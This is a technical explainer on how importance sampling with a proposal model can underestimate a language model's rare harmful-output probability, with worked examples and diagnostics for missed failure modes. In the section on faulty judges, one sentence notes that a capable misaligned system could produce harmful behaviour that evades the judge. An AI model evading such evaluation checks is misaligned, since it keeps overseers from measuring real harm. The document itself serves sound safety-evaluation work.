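# Importance-sampling bias when the proposal model fails differently from the target model

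## How reweighted samples estimate a rare failure, and what "bias" means

Importance sampling estimates a probability under one distribution using samples from another. It helps when an event is so rare that direct sampling would almost never produce it. One samples instead from a substitute distribution under which the event is common, and weights each sample to correct for the substitution. The method is much older than its use on language models. Owen (2018), in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, mentions electrical blackouts and insurance company failures among its uses. Researchers now also use it to estimate the small probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. The substitute is then usually a second model, often an altered copy of the first, that gives such answers more often.

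Reweighting is exact in theory, but in practice the estimate can be wrong, and is then usually too low, when the proposal and target models produce the failure in different ways. People tend to call any such error "bias", although some of these errors disappear with enough samples and others never do.

### The cost of counting failures

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully once in a million times. An evaluator who samples 10,000 answers has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. Yet at a million such queries a day, the model would produce one harmful answer a day on average. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use this calculation to motivate their method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Finding no harmful answers in 10,000 samples excludes, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above roughly 3 in 10,000, which is three hundred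 times the true rate in this example.

Naive Monte Carlo means sampling from the model itself and counting failures. If μ is the failure probability and n is the number of samples, the observed fraction of failures has mean μ and standard deviation √(μ(1−μ)/n). When μ is small, the relative error is about 1/√(nμ), so it depends only on nμ, the expected number of failures in the sample. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and hence about 100/μ samples. That is 10⁸ samples for a one-in-a-million failure and 10¹¹ for a one-in-a-billion failure. Owen and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) both give the 10¹¹ figure.

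Naive Monte Carlo has no bias, meaning that its estimates average to the true failure probability over infinitely many runs, but no single run in the example comes close to that probability. With 10,000 samples per run, 99% of runs give an estimate of zero, and nearly all the rest give 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

### Reweighting

The target model, p, is the model under test. The proposal model, q, supplies the samples because it fails more often than p. The failure event is the set of outputs that count as failures, which a rule or a judge fixes before sampling starts. A judge is a classifier or another model that decides whether an output counts. In the main experiment of Angell and colleagues, the judge scores each answer between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful.

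A failure event usually contains several failure modes, which are groups of similar outputs. For example, a model that gives dangerous instructions might comply outright, refuse and then comply, or put the instructions into a story. Even a simple event like "this word appears somewhere in the output" has many modes, because the word can appear at any position and after many different openings.

Let Φ(y) equal 1 if the output y belongs to the failure event and 0 otherwise, and keep the prompt fixed. Summing over all possible outputs:

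μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y)

= Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · Φ(y)

= the mean of w(y) Φ(y) when y comes from q, with w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

The ratio w(y) is the importance weight. One draws n outputs from the proposal, adds up the weights of those that are failures, and divides by n:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) Φ(yᵢ).

In the simplest case, the failure event is a single output with probability one in a million under the target and one in a hundred under the proposal. Each occurrence has a weight of 1/10,000. Ten thousand samples from the proposal contain about a hundred occurrences, so their weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million. Naive Monte Carlo would need about a hundred million samples to produce as many occurrences.

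An estimator is unbiased if its average over infinitely many runs equals the true value. Owen proves this for μ̂ by showing that, in the expectation, the q(y) in the weight's denominator cancels the probability q(y) of sampling the output, leaving p(y)Φ(y). This works only for outputs the proposal can produce, so the expectation is the target's probability of failures with q(y) > 0. It equals μ if the proposal can produce every failure the target can, which is the condition Yang and colleagues state. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every output the target can, including harmless ones. This stricter condition is convenient because it covers any event one later decides to study, but the plain estimator is unbiased without it.

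The proof doesn't require the two models to be similar, but their similarity affects the size of the error in a single run. The perfect proposal would produce only the target's failures, in the same relative proportions as the target does. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single sample would give the answer. Nobody can build that proposal without already knowing μ, so real proposals differ from it to varying degrees.

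### Where a language model's weights come from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the next token is a random draw from that distribution. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To weight an output from the proposal, the evaluator runs the same text through the target, reads off the probability that the target assigns to each token, and multiplies the ratios:

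w(y) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ for an output of k tokens, where each r is the target's probability of that token divided by the proposal's.

This makes language models convenient subjects, since the weights are exact and take little more compute than a second pass over the text. However, the evaluator needs both models' token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window does not show. For a model that reasons before it answers, Angell and colleagues include both the reasoning and the answer in the weight. The method also works for conversations, where only the model's own turns contribute ratios because the user's turns follow the same distribution whichever model is replying.

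Because each weight is a product over tokens, the weights can vary widely. If the target's probability is 10% above the proposal's at each of 50 tokens, the weight is about 117, and if it is 10% below at each, the weight is about 0.005. Small per-token differences between the models can therefore make the weights of two short paragraphs differ by a factor of more than 20,000.

### Sampling outputs and sampling inputs

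So far we have held the prompt fixed and treated the model's random choice of words as the source of failure. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), instead uses random inputs and a deterministic model that always emits its most probable next token. It estimates how often a random input, for example a string of hexadecimal characters, makes the model emit one particular token. The proposal here is a second distribution over inputs, and the weight is the ratio of an input's probabilities under the two distributions. This setup doesn't require a second language model.

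The algebra is the same, with failing inputs in place of failing outputs, but the two probabilities measure different things. A fixed-prompt estimate applies to one prompt and can change a lot when a user rephrases that prompt. An estimate over inputs is only as relevant as the chosen input distribution. ARC also describes a case where sampling inputs fails because the model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero, even though the probability is easy to work out by treating the hash as random.

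### The errors that people call bias

Missing support, the simplest case of true bias, occurs when the proposal gives probability zero to failures that the target can produce. The expectation of μ̂ is then lower than μ by exactly the target's probability of those failures. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every token some positive probability, so strict missing support is less common than one might expect. It arises when the proposal's sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, as many default settings do, or when its outputs have a shorter length limit than the target's. Drawing more samples reduces the estimate's variance but does not remove this bias.

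Under-coverage is a matter of degree. The proposal can produce all of the target's failures, but it gives some of them far too little probability relative to their share of those failures. A proposal may raise the probability of every failure and still under-cover one mode if it raises the others a million times more. Most runs contain no under-covered failures and come out low (typical underestimation). The estimator remains unbiased because, in the rare runs that do contain one, its enormous weight pushes the estimate far above the truth.

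In such a run, according to Choi and Glynn (2025) in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, the sample contains plenty of failures, all with moderate weights, and the sample variance is small, but the most probable part of the event under the target has yet to appear. In their analysis, a poor proposal with too few samples yields either no hits or an estimate of the probability of some smaller event inside the real one. The second outcome is worse than naive Monte Carlo with no hits, where the evaluator at least knows that nothing has turned up. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the necessary number of samples grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between the proposal and the target's failures, and that with far fewer samples the estimate will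 probably be too low. The result assumes that the logarithms of the weights cluster around their mean, which they often do in large systems. More samples cure typical underestimation in principle, but the number required may be too large to be feasible, as in the hash example.

Plain variance is the scatter that remains once a run reliably includes all the modes that matter. Estimates then fall on both sides of the truth, and taking four times as many samples halves the error. Under-coverage also increases the formal variance, which is probably why the two are often confused. Ordinary scatter shows up in the spread of the sampled weights, while the variance from an under-covered mode comes from weights that are missing from most runs.

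When the weights can be computed only up to an unknown constant, it is common to divide by their sum instead of n, so that the constant cancels. This self-normalised estimator has a further bias, because it is a ratio of two random quantities and the mean of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the means. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022) note in *BR-SNIS* that self-normalisation can reduce the spread of the estimates but introduces bias. With a reasonable proposal, the bias is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

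Self-normalisation is still poorly suited to estimating rare failures. The denominator involves every output, so the proposal must cover the target's harmless outputs too, as Owen points out. A proposal that produces almost only failures would give harmless outputs too little weight in the denominator and push the estimate upward. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct an extreme case in which, with too few samples, the self-normalised estimate is almost always exactly 1 even though the true probability can be close to zero. Language models provide normalised probabilities for their outputs, so there is seldom a reason to accept this risk.

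Wrong weights are easy to overlook, and drawing more samples does not correct them. The formula must use the probabilities with which the text was actually sampled. If the proposal ran at one temperature (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is) and the evaluator computes its probabilities at another, every weight is wrong. Small discrepancies between two pieces of software can also accumulate. If the logarithm of each token's ratio is off by 0.01 in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token answer is off by a factor of about 150.

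They also do not correct for a faulty judge, which causes a different kind of error. The estimator correctly estimates the probability of whatever the judge flags, but this may differ from the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades the judge.

The last error comes from using the same samples both to choose the proposal and to compute the estimate. The proof of unbiasedness requires q to be fixed before the samples are drawn. If an evaluator tries several proposals and keeps the one with the steadiest weights, the choice tends to favour proposals whose samples happened to miss the large weights, and those runs give low estimates. Owen similarly warns that when a method improves the proposal over several rounds, it is unsafe to average the rounds according to their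 estimated variances, because those variances tend to be correlated with the estimates. More samples often reduce the bias from reuse, but drawing a fresh set for the final estimate removes it. Yang and colleagues do this by computing their final estimate from new outputs of the trained proposal.

Fresh samples do not correct the estimate when the search has missed a mode. Owen illustrates this with the event that the larger of two independent normal variables exceeds 6. Either variable can cause the event, so there are two equally likely modes. A popular adaptive method, given ten rounds of 1,000 samples, moves its proposal towards one of them and underestimates the probability by about half. An estimate from fresh samples would be formally unbiased, because the normal density is positive everywhere, but in nearly every run it would still be about half the true value.

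## What the mathematics shows when two models fail differently

In Owen's example the two modes were equally likely, so a proposal that missed one of them missed half the probability. A proposal that misses the larger of two unequal modes misses more than half, and such a case is simple enough to work out exactly.

Suppose a safety-trained model gives dangerous instructions either at once (mode A) or after opening its response with a refusal (mode B). The proposal model is an altered copy that complies at once about half the time and otherwise refuses. The probabilities below are hypothetical, and all outputs within a row have the same importance weight.

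| Output | Target, p | Proposal, q | Weight, p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, mode A | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Failure, mode B | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 80 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | about 0.5 | about 2 |

The target's failure probability μ is 10⁻⁴, and four-fifths of it comes from mode B.

A proposal that fails this often can still have such a low q(B) if the alteration makes it either comply at once or keep refusing. Suppose the target opens with a refusal almost every time and then complies in one of every 12,500 such answers, which gives mode B a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal opens with the same refusals half the time and then complies in only one of every 500,000 such answers, which gives 10⁻⁶. Mode B is therefore 80 times rarer under the proposal, because the opening refusal is half as likely and complying after it is 40 times rarer. The harmless outputs are the refusals that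 the models keep to. These are half as likely under the proposal, so their weight is about 2.

An evaluator now draws 1,000 outputs from the proposal. About 500 are A failures, and the chance of at least one B failure is 0.1%. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the estimate is therefore about 500 × (4 × 10⁻⁵)/1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, five times too low. It varies little between these runs because only the number of A failures changes. The standard error is 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ and the 95% interval is about ±1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the true value is about 126 standard errors above the estimate. In the remaining run, a single B failure adds 80/1,000, which raises the estimate to about 0.08, 800 times too high. The average over all runs is 0.999 × (2 × 10⁻⁵) + 0.001 × 0.08, which equals the true value of 10⁻⁴ because the estimator is unbiased.

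### Failures the proposal cannot produce

If q(B) were exactly zero, mode B would be a case of missing support. With S for the set of outputs that the proposal can produce, the expectation is:

E[μ̂] = Σ over S of q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · Φ(y)

= Σ over S of p(y) Φ(y)

= μ − (the target's probability of failures outside S).

Since n doesn't appear, the expectation with q(B) = 0 would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ at a thousand samples and at a trillion.

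In language models, decoding settings can make the proposal give zero probability to outputs that the target can produce. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen cut-off. Both give every other token zero probability. The proposal can't generate an output that contains even one discarded token, so it misses a larger share of the target's outputs as length grows. If 1% of the target's probability at each step falls on tokens that the proposal discards, the proposal can generate only about 13% of the target's 200-token outputs. Using the same cut-off for both models doesn't solve the problem, because they rank tokens differently and the proposal may discard a token that the target keeps.

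Truncation also rescales the probabilities of the tokens that remain. An evaluator who computes weights from the proposal's untruncated probabilities will get weights that are too large, by up to about 5% per token at a cut-off of 0.95, or up to a factor of 169 over 100 tokens. This error raises the estimate and can hide the fact that failures are missing from it.

Length limits have a similar effect, since a proposal that stops after 256 tokens cannot produce a failure that begins at token 300. Output filters also have this effect if they drop some of the proposal's outputs before judging. A filter that discards answers opening with a refusal, perhaps to save on judging costs, would remove mode B entirely. If the software then draws replacements for the discarded answers, each surviving answer y has a higher probability than q(y), and the evaluator must correct the weights for that too.

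Nearly the same identity describes a typical run when q(B) is tiny but positive. Take any set M of failures. A run of n samples misses M with probability (1 − q(M))ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n q(M)) when q(M) is small. In the runs that miss it, the average estimate is

(μ − p(M)) / (1 − q(M)),

because every sample comes from outside M, where each output is slightly likelier than q(y). For small q(M) this is almost exactly μ − p(M), the value the estimator would have if the proposal could not produce M at all. With 1,000 samples, q(B) = 10⁻⁶ and q(B) = 0 therefore give the same result in all but one run in a thousand. The difference shows only at around a million samples, when a proposal with q(B) = 10⁻⁶ begins to produce a B failure in most runs.

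### Why a high failure rate is not enough

The variance shows how a proposal can fail half the time and still be worse than no proposal. Let r be the proposal's total failure probability. For failures only, write p′(y) = p(y)/μ and q′(y) = q(y)/r, the two models' distributions within the failure event. The weight of a failure is then

w(y) = (μ/r) · (p′(y)/q′(y)).

The factor μ/r is the same for every failure and reflects how much more often the proposal fails overall. The other factor varies from failure to failure unless the two models distribute their failures in the same way. The chi-square divergence χ² measures this variation. It is the average of (p′/q′ − 1)² over the proposal's failures, and it is zero when p′ and q′ agree. Since p′/q′ averages 1 under q′, its mean square is 1 + χ², and so the mean of w²Φ under the proposal is (μ²/r)(1 + χ²). Subtracting μ² and dividing by n gives

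Var(μ̂) = (μ²/n) · [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ].

Yang and colleagues use this decomposition to design their training objective and call its two terms event scarcity and weight dispersion. Event scarcity falls as the proposal fails more often, while weight dispersion depends mainly on whether the proposal's failures occur in the same proportions as the target's.

In the example, r is about 0.5, so event scarcity is only 1. But mode B accounts for 0.8 of the failure probability under the target and 2 × 10⁻⁶ under the proposal, which makes χ² about 320,000 and weight dispersion about 640,000. For naive Monte Carlo, r equals μ and χ² is zero, so the bracket is 1/μ − 1, or 9,999. The proposal's variance is therefore 64 times that of naive Monte Carlo.

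Setting the two variances equal gives a simple criterion. A proposal has a lower variance than naive Monte Carlo only if

r/μ > 1 + χ².

The proposal in the example raises the failure rate 5,000-fold, but to break even it would have to raise it 320,000-fold.

Making the proposal fail more often in the same way would not help. Modes A and B contribute p(A)²/q(A) = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and p(B)²/q(B) = 6.4 × 10⁻³ to the mean squared weight. Raising q(A) from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce only the first term, changing the variance by less than one part in ten million. A proposal with q(A) = 0.02 and q(B) = 0.08 fails only 10% of the time, so an evaluator comparing failure rates would reject it, but it is much better because it keeps the target's proportions. Its χ² is zero, every failure has a weight of 0.001, and 1,000 samples estimate μ with a relative standard error of 9.5%.

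The variance can also make a proposal look much worse than it is in a typical run. Suppose this second proposal under-covers a further mode with a target probability of 10⁻⁷ and a proposal probability of 10⁻¹³. This mode alone adds 0.1 to the mean squared weight and makes the variance about 1,000 times that of naive Monte Carlo. Yet nearly every run would miss the mode and still give a good estimate, because missing it lowers the estimate by only 0.1%. The error in a typical run depends on how much of the target's failure probability lies in outputs that the sample is unlikely to contain.

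### How many samples are enough

For this reason, Chatterjee and Diaconis work with the logarithms of the weights instead of the variance. Let D be the average of log(w(y)/μ) over the target's failures, where w(y)/μ is the normalised weight of a failure y. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the proposal from the target's failure distribution. Their rule is that about e^D samples are necessary and sufficient, provided the log weights are close to their average.

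The average must be over failures, because a comparison of the models' outputs as a whole would be meaningless here. Almost all the target's outputs are harmless and have a weight of about 2, so the KL divergence over all outputs is only 0.69. Its exponential is 2. For the target's failures the calculation is

D = 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(800,000) ≈ 10.7,

and e^D is about 44,000. That is still far too few. Mode B appears about once in a million samples, so 96% of runs of 44,000 samples would miss it and give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

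| Samples per run | Runs with no B failure | Estimate in those runs | Estimate with one B failure | Naive runs with no failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.08 | 90% |
| 44,000 | 96% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0018 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0001 | practically none |

The importance-sampling estimate takes a million samples to reach the right order of magnitude in most runs. Reducing its relative standard error to 10% would take 64 million samples, whereas naive Monte Carlo needs one million.

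The rule fails because the log weights do not lie close to their average. They are −0.9 for A and 13.6 for B, and neither is near the average of 10.7. Mode A accounts for a fifth of the target's failures, and including it in the average lowers the exponential from 800,000 to 44,000, even though sampling A does not help find B. The problem persists in more extreme cases. As q(B) shrinks, the average and standard deviation of the log weights grow together, and their ratio stays close to two. The KL figure then grows in proportion to q(B) to the power −0.8, while the true requirement grows in proportion to 1/q(B), so the gap widens.

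None of this contradicts the theorem, which includes a term for the spread. It states that with n = e^(D+t) samples the mean absolute relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log normalised weight > D + t/2),

where P is the probability over the target's failures. In the example this probability stays at 0.8 until n reaches about 14.6 million. Up to that point the bound is above 1.7, which is no guarantee at all, since an estimate of zero has a relative error of only 1. The matching lower bound is similarly loose. For 1,000 samples it limits the chance of an estimate of at least half the true value to 55%, when the actual chance is 0.1%. A practitioner who remembers only "e to the KL divergence" loses the part of the theorem that matters when there are several modes.

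*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper condition. For a sequence of problems in which the failure may become ever rarer and the sample size n may change with it, the paper proves that the ratio of the estimate to the truth converges to 1 if and only if the normalised weight of a random target failure, divided by n, converges to zero. The result requires no assumption about concentration. It is about limits, but it gives the right answer here as a rule of thumb: 80% of the target's failures have a normalised weight of 800,000, so n must be well above 800,000. The rule also correctly handles the tiny mode from the previous subsection, which has an enormous weight but only 0.1% of the failures.

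Rearranging the condition shows that the ratio q(y)/p(y) must be much larger than 1/(nμ) for nearly all of the target's failures. With 1,000 samples and μ = 10⁻⁴, the proposal must make every substantial mode much more than ten times as likely as the target does. The proposal in the example makes A 25,000 times more likely and B 80 times less likely. When naive Monte Carlo would already succeed, 1/(nμ) is small, and the proposal can even make some failures a little rarer.

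Beh and colleagues also compare this with the number of failures in the sample. For naive Monte Carlo, a large expected number of failures is enough for convergence. For importance sampling it is necessary but not sufficient, and a typical run of the example contains 500 failures without having converged. A small divergence does guarantee frequent failures, since r is always at least e^(−D), but the converse is false.

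Variance and KL divergence can give very different sample sizes even without separate modes. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^D is at most one plus the corresponding chi-square divergence, and that the gap between them has no upper limit. The variance depends heavily on rare large weights because it squares them, while the logarithm in the KL divergence dampens their influence. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) observes that an estimator with infinite mean square error can still have a moderate average absolute error. The dampening helps when the large weights belong to a negligible part of the event. In the two-mode example they belong to most of it, so the variance is the better guide, and the relative standard error falls to 100% at a sample size of about 640,000.

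So far the proposal has either covered a mode or missed it, but it can also fail differently by degrees. Beh and colleagues analyse a case with normally distributed inputs, where failure means going beyond a threshold in one particular direction. The best normal proposal has the same mean and covariance as the failures, and its divergence D stays near 0.42 however rare the failure becomes. A proposal that points in a slightly different direction increases D by at least

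½ m² (1 − c²),

where m is the average distance of the failures along the true direction and c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. For a threshold of five standard deviations, which an input exceeds once in 3.5 million draws, m is about 5.2. An error of 26 degrees then multiplies e^D by at least 13, and an error of 60 degrees by at least 24,000. Since m increases with the threshold, the same angular error costs more the rarer the failure is.

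Even the well-aligned proposal produces weights with heavy tails. Beh and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that naive Monte Carlo may converge faster once the sample is large enough for both methods to work. This possible advantage matters little when failures are so rare that naive sampling finds none.

### Small differences over long outputs

In language models the two kinds of mismatch combine, because a weight is a product over tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that a large weight can come from severe under-coverage at one step or moderate under-coverage at several. In Mode B it comes mainly from one step. The proposal is 40 times less likely than the target to turn from refusing to complying, and nothing later in the answer makes up for it. Yang and colleagues warn that training a proposal can lead to this problem, because the proposal may learn to fail through text that is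 unnatural for the target and neglect the ways the target would actually fail.

Gradual mismatch needs no missed mode. A constant difference between the models is harmless if it multiplies the weight of every failure by the same amount, because it then becomes part of the factor μ/r and leaves χ² at zero. The damage comes from differences that vary from one failure to another. As a simple model, suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the models typically differ by about 10% per token. Over k tokens the log weight has a standard deviation of 0.1√k. If it is roughly normal, then within the failure event

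1 + χ² = e^(0.01k).

This equals 2.7 for 100 tokens, 148 for 500 and about 22,000 for 1,000. By the criterion above, a proposal for 1,000-token failures would have to raise the failure rate more than 22,000-fold just to match the variance of naive Monte Carlo, even though it agrees with the target to within about 10% at a typical token.

Typical estimates are affected less than the variance, because the KL divergence within the event grows half as fast as the logarithm of 1 + χ². For 1,000 tokens, the exponential of the KL divergence is 148, so the evaluator needs a sample with many times 148 failures, rather than many times 22,000. With far fewer, most estimates are too low. The median weight of the proposal's failures is 1/148 of the mean, and the mean depends on a few outputs whose token ratios happen to multiply to a large weight. The proposal rarely produces these outputs, even though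 it produces every kind of failure in this case.

In an example where the effect of length can be calculated exactly, Chatterjee and Diaconis reweight a binomial distribution with 100 trials from success probability 0.5 to 0.7. One can read this as a text with 100 choices between two words, where the proposal picks the first word half the time and the target picks it 70% of the time. The KL rule gives about 3,700 samples, and a calculation from the variance gives 2.8 million. With 200 choices the KL figure becomes 14 million, because doubling the length doubles the divergence and therefore squares its exponential. The log weights here are sums of many independent terms, so they become more concentrated relative to their average as the text gets longer, and the rule becomes more reliable on the logarithmic scale.

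Real text is less regular than either model. Tokens depend on one another, and a choice in the first sentence can determine most of what follows. Long outputs can therefore have both problems. A few early choices may separate the modes, while hundreds of later ones make the weights within each mode more uneven. A proposal that reaches all the modes may still be inadequate for answers of 1,000 tokens because its weights vary too much, and steady weights on short answers don't rule out a missed mode.

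### The bias from dividing by the weights

Self-normalisation replaces the divisor n with the sum of all the weights, and the size of the resulting bias is easy to derive. Let N be the sample average of wΦ and W the sample average of w, so that the estimate is N/W. Their means are μ and 1. Expanding 1/W around 1 and taking expectations gives

E[N/W] ≈ μ − Cov(N, W) + μ Var(W).

Both corrections involve averages of n independent terms, so both are proportional to 1/n. They combine into

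bias ≈ −(μ(1 − μ)/n) · (a − b),

where a is the average weight of the target's failures and b is the average weight of its harmless outputs. The bias is negative when the proposal under-covers failures more than harmless outputs, and positive when it under-covers harmless outputs more.

In the two-mode example, a is 64, almost entirely because of mode B, and b is about 2. With 1,000 samples, the formula gives a bias of −6.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% of μ, and a direct calculation over all possible runs gives nearly the same value. The estimate from a typical run is still 80% too low, because the weights of A failures and harmless outputs together average about 1, so dividing by that average changes almost nothing. In the rare run with a B failure, self-normalisation lowers the estimate from 0.08 to 0.074. Self-normalisation therefore adds a small true bias without reducing the estimator's main problem,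 under-coverage.

The approximation holds only while W stays close to 1. If a proposal fails 99.9% of the time and matches the target exactly within the failure event, each harmless output has a weight of about 1,000. For 1,000 samples, the formula then gives a bias of about +10⁻⁴, enough to double the estimate. The actual bias is much larger, because 37% of such runs contain no harmless output. In those runs the numerator and denominator are the same sum, so the estimate is exactly 1, and the average over all runs is therefore at least 0.37. If the numerator were divided by n instead, the same proposal would give the failure probability to within about 0.1% in a typical run.

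## Whether the samples can reveal a missed failure mode

An evaluator who doesn't know the true failure probability has to judge an estimate mainly from the samples behind it. In the two-mode example, almost every run of 1,000 samples misses mode B, in which the model refuses and then complies. The table compares the usual diagnostics for such a run with those for the rare run that contains one B failure. The last column gives exact values, calculated from the two models' full distributions.

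| Diagnostic (1,000 samples) | Run with no B failure | Run with one B failure | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the estimate | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| Effective sample size ratio, all outputs | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Effective sample size ratio, failures only | 1 | 0.002 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Largest weight's share of the estimate | 0.2% | over 99.9% | – |
| Average weight | 1.00 ± 0.03 | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 1 |

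The diagnostics give a warning only when B has already appeared in the samples. If an evaluator then discards that run as an outlier, an unbiased procedure becomes biased, because the remaining runs average 2 × 10⁻⁵ however many there are.

### Standard error, effective sample size and the largest weight

The standard error comes from the scatter of the sampled terms:

SE = √[ Σ (wᵢΦᵢ − μ̂)² / (n(n − 1)) ].

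It measures plain variance well, but in a run without B it is about 4,000 times smaller than the exact value.

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread. There are two versions, and Yang and colleagues use both:

full-batch ratio = (Σwᵢ)² / (n Σwᵢ²)

in-event ratio = (ΣwᵢΦᵢ)² / (m ΣΦᵢwᵢ²), where m is the number of failures in the sample.

Either ratio equals 1 when all the weights in it are equal, and falls to 1/n or 1/m when one weight dominates.

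The full-batch ratio is a poor guide to a rare failure because harmless outputs dominate it. In the example, they contribute about 2 to the mean squared weight, and mode B contributes only 0.0064. Even with an infinite sample, mode B would lower the ratio only from 0.500 to 0.4985, so this diagnostic would miss B at any sample size. The ratio can also raise a false alarm, as it does for the proposal in the discussion of self-normalisation that fails 99.9% of the time. That proposal's full-batch ratio is only 0.001, although its plain estimate is accurate. In simulations, *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) found that a very small general effective sample size did not always mean a poor estimate. An effective sample size specific to the quantity of interest was more informative, and estimates tended to be far from the truth when it was close to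 one.

The in-event ratio does measure the right quantity, since its exact value is 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence between the two models' failure distributions. In the example that value is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, but a run with no B failures gives 1, the best possible value. Even the run with one B failure gives 0.002, several hundred times too high, because 500 failures cannot produce a ratio below 1/500. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) criticises this built-in limit, which prevents the ratio from detecting an estimator with infinite variance. Only a low value is therefore informative, as *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) also cautions.

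Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, demonstrates the problem on neural samplers, networks trained to draw from a given probability density. The target density had eight well-separated components, and the sampler reproduced one of them exactly. Its effective sample size ratio was about 0.99, although it missed 87% of the target's probability. Xu also proves that if a sampler's log density is within δ of the correct value wherever it puts any probability, the exact ratio is at least e^(−4δ), however much of the target it misses. For δ = 0.1, the ratio is at least 0.67.

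Yang and colleagues say that the observed ratio does not certify its exact value, since unobserved modes can make χ² arbitrarily large while the observed ratio stays high. They use it only as feedback during training. The algorithm strengthens a penalty that keeps the proposal close to the target model when the ratio falls below a threshold, and relaxes the penalty when the ratio rises above it. If the proposal loses a mode, the remaining weights become more even and the ratio rises, so the algorithm may relax the penalty when it should strengthen it.

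The largest weight's share is simpler:

share = max(wᵢΦᵢ) / Σ wᵢΦᵢ.

The heaviest failure's share of the failures' total weight is closely related to the in-event effective sample size, which, counted in samples, always lies between 1/share and 1/share². A share of 50% therefore means that the failures are equivalent to between two and four equally weighted ones. Unlike the effective sample size, the share identifies a particular output that the evaluator can read. If the heaviest failure opens with a refusal and all the others comply at once, the evaluator has found the type of failure that the proposal produces too rarely. A small share gives no such lead, and in the example the share is 0.2% in nearly every run.

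### Whether the weights average to one

The expected average weight over all outputs, including harmless ones, is the target's total probability of outputs that the proposal can produce. This equals 1 unless the target can produce outputs that the proposal cannot. Xu proves the corresponding result for neural samplers, where comparing the average with its expected value requires a separate estimate of the target's normalising constant. For language models, the check needs no such estimate because the correct value is known in advance.

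The average-weight check responds to missing support but not to under-coverage. If the proposal can produce every output, the expected average is exactly 1, however badly the proposal distributes its probability. Most runs of the example miss B, which lowers their average by only 8 × 10⁻⁵, while random variation is about 0.03. Reducing that variation to 8 × 10⁻⁵ would take about 156 million samples. If q(B) were exactly zero, the average weight would be the only diagnostic in the table that could reveal it, but sampling from the target would reveal B with far fewer samples, since a million would contain about 80 B failures. Averaging the weights of failures alone does not help either, because their expected average is μ/r, where r is the proposal's failure rate and μ is the unknown quantity being estimated.

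The average weight is more useful for finding large errors in the calculation. A temperature mismatch, a systematic difference between two pieces of software, or severe truncation will usually move it away from 1. If truncation leaves the proposal able to generate only 13% of the target's outputs, correctly computed weights average 0.13. But an evaluator who forgets to rescale the proposal's probabilities after truncation may miss the problem. If the two models are identical before truncation, every weight computed this way is 1, and so is the average, even if the proposal can't generate most of the target's outputs. An average below 1 is also ambiguous for long outputs, because rare, very large weights may not have appeared yet.

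### The Pareto tail index

The diagnostics so far describe the weights in the sample. The Pareto tail index, written k̂, uses the shape of the largest weights to predict how large the unseen ones could be. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, take the M largest of n weights, where M is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. Under this distribution, the probability that a weight exceeds the cut-off u by more than x, given that it exceeds u at all, is

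(1 + kx/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and k the heaviness of the tail. A positive k means that only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite from k = 1/2 and the mean from k = 1.

Vehtari and colleagues interpret the fitted value as follows:

| k̂ | Behaviour in their simulations and theory |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Importance sampling is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Variance is finite, but the error of plain importance sampling grows towards 1/2 |
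| 1/2 to 0.7 | Usable if the largest weights are smoothed with the fitted distribution |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is impractically slow and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | The mean of the fitted distribution does not exist, and bias can be large |

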